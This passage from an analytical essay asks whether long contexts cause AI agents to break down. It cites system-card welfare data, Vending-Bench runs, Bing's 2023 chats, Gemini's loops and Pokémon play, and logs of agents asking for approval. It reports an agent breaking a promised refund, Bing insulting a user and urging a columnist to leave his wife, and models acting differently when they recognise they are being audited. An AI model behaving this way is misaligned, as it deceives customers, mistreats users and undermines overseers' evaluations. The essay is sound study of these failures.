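A long context could also lead to dismay by causing failures. A model may lose track of an agreed rule, break it, and respond with dismay when the user complains. Context rot would be part of the cause, but the model would be reacting to the complaint it has just read.

The model expressed negative affect in response to abuse in only about 24 of the 20,000 chat conversations, but this doesn't show that abuse rarely affects it. The rate depends on how many users were abusive. It would be about a quarter if 100 were, and about 1% if 2,000 were. Clio also looked for expressed emotion, so it would probably count a polite design review that left out two flaws as neutral. An accusation from much earlier in the conversation is more likely to cause that kind of omission than an outburst.

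The card's data on training suggest that difficulty is a common cause of distress. When Mythos 5.1 was very uncertain and kept reversing its answer, it was three to five times as likely to express distress. Anthropic estimates that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress, and that the rest arose on tasks that were difficult or hard to verify. An agent whose work gets harder may therefore express more distress late in an episode even if nothing unpleasant happened earlier.

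Other cards report similar findings. The Claude Mythos Preview card has a section on distress at task failure. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's affect in training, deployment and audits as neutral to mildly positive. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the November card for the newest models and found few surprises in its welfare assessment. The review gives task failure its own heading, so it was probably still a prominent cause of negative affect.

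Anthropic also audits its models in simulated situations, and ran more than 4,000 investigations per model for the September card. Simulations could supply the controlled early events that live conversations lack, but a model may recognize that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports Anthropic's finding that this recognition was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the November card barely estimates how much the recognition changes behavior, or in which direction. Real conversations are worth watching as well, because a model that suspects a test might be more patient with a simulated bully than with a real one.

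### Breakdowns in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. They started with $500, ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of about $2,200, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime.

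The breakdowns showed no clear correlation with when the agent's context filled up. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that agents went wrong because they had just begun to lose old text. The result is weak evidence about million-token contexts, because the software kept only about the last 30,000 tokens of an agent's history, plus any notes the agent had saved.

The mistake about the delivery started the trouble in the FBI run, but recent text in the agent's context better explains why the trouble continued. The agent was charged another $2 each day, and its latest messages included its own statements that the business had closed. A correct account of the delivery might have ended the episode at any point, but the agent kept interpreting new events in light of its earlier conclusion.

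Newer models do much better. In November 2025 Andon Labs, the company behind the test, released *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a full year and also starts agents with $500. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Agents that regularly abandoned their business could hardly earn this much, so the breakdowns of early 2025 are weak evidence about current models.

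Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. The agent's opening instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and they probably did influence its behavior much later in the run. But unlike an old accusation, such an instruction applies to every later decision, and the software normally keeps it in the context throughout.

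### Bing's long chats

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited number of users. Within days, users posted conversations in which it insulted them, insisted on obvious errors or declared its love for them. On 15 February, Microsoft wrote that the chatbot could become repetitive or depart from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Two days later, the company limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day.

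Microsoft gave two explanations. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. The first resembles what Zhang and colleagues found in their experiments, where models solved the wrong problem when the input contained many similar ones. Copying the user's tone requires only a few recent messages in the wrong tone.

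The best-known conversation lasted about two hours. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, asked the chatbot about its hidden desires, and it later told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave some advice and then declared its love again. This looks like uncued influence, because the question had nothing to do with love, but the influence need not have come from far back, since the chatbot had also been declaring its love in the messages just before the question.

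Another exchange shows that the chatbot could turn hostile without a long conversation history. A user asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and, after the user corrected it a few times, told him that he had not been a good user. The ongoing disagreement is enough to explain the hostility without an earlier cause.

The five-turn limit removes distant events and recent build-up at the same time, so it does not show which text mattered. The conversations were also short by current standards. GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot, had a context window of about 8,000 or 32,000 tokens when OpenAI released it the following month. A two-hour chat might fill much of that window but only a few percent of a current one.

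### Gemini's loops and fixations

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini models posted transcripts in which the model condemned itself after failing at programming tasks. In one, it called itself a disgrace to its profession, family and species, then repeated dozens of times in a row that it was a disgrace. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Gemini for developers, called the behavior an infinite looping bug that Google was working to fix.

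Recent text easily explains the loop itself. Each repetition adds another copy of the sentence to the end of the context, which makes the model more likely to write it again. If each repetition has a 98% chance of being followed by another, a loop lasts 50 repetitions on average. The self-criticism that started the loop probably drew on earlier text, since the model had already failed to fix the program several times. But those failures concerned the task it was still working on, and the latest one was never far back in the context.

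Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game *Pokémon Blue* for hundreds of hours, using software that summarized its progress. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. False statements about the game also got into its goals and summaries. Google calls this context poisoning and reports that it could take a very long time to undo, while the agent pursued impossible or irrelevant goals.

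An early mistake is a good explanation for such a fixation, because without it the agent would have had no reason to pursue the false goal. The mistake lasted because the summaries and goals kept repeating it, and the agent did not have to reread the original passage.

The same report describes a reaction to the agent's current situation. When its Pokémon were close to defeat, the agent's reasoning repeatedly returned to healing them or escaping, and it sometimes stopped using a tool it had been using to navigate. Google describes this as simulated panic. The agent's earlier experiences add little to the explanation because the danger was present at that moment.

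### Old causes, recent causes and harder work

Live use reveals behavior that nobody thought to test for, such as Bing's conduct in long chats, which surprised its developer. It also reveals rare behavior. A reaction that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would appear about 20 times in Clio's sample of 20,000, but a study with 50 runs would have about a 95% chance of missing it.

A log is much less informative about causes. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 episodes in a company's log are easy tasks that finish within an hour, and that agents ask for approval before 1% of their actions in these tasks. The other 100 are hard tasks that last ten hours, with requests before 8% of actions throughout. The average request rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7% in the first hour and 8% in the tenth. It rises because only the hard tasks are left, not because any agent became more cautious.

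The company could avoid this error by following only the long episodes from their first hour to their tenth. But the work may still change during an episode. The billing agent might spend its first hours copying tables to a test system and its last hours switching live payments to the new database. A sensible agent would ask for more approvals at the end, even if the user had been polite throughout.

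Old and recent causes are also hard to separate, because users who are hostile early on tend to be hostile later too. If logs show that agents write shorter reviews for these users, the cause could be the latest rude message rather than the early ones. The company could compare only episodes in which the last 100,000 tokens were equally polite, but the agent's notes and rules might still differ between users who were hostile early on and those who weren't.
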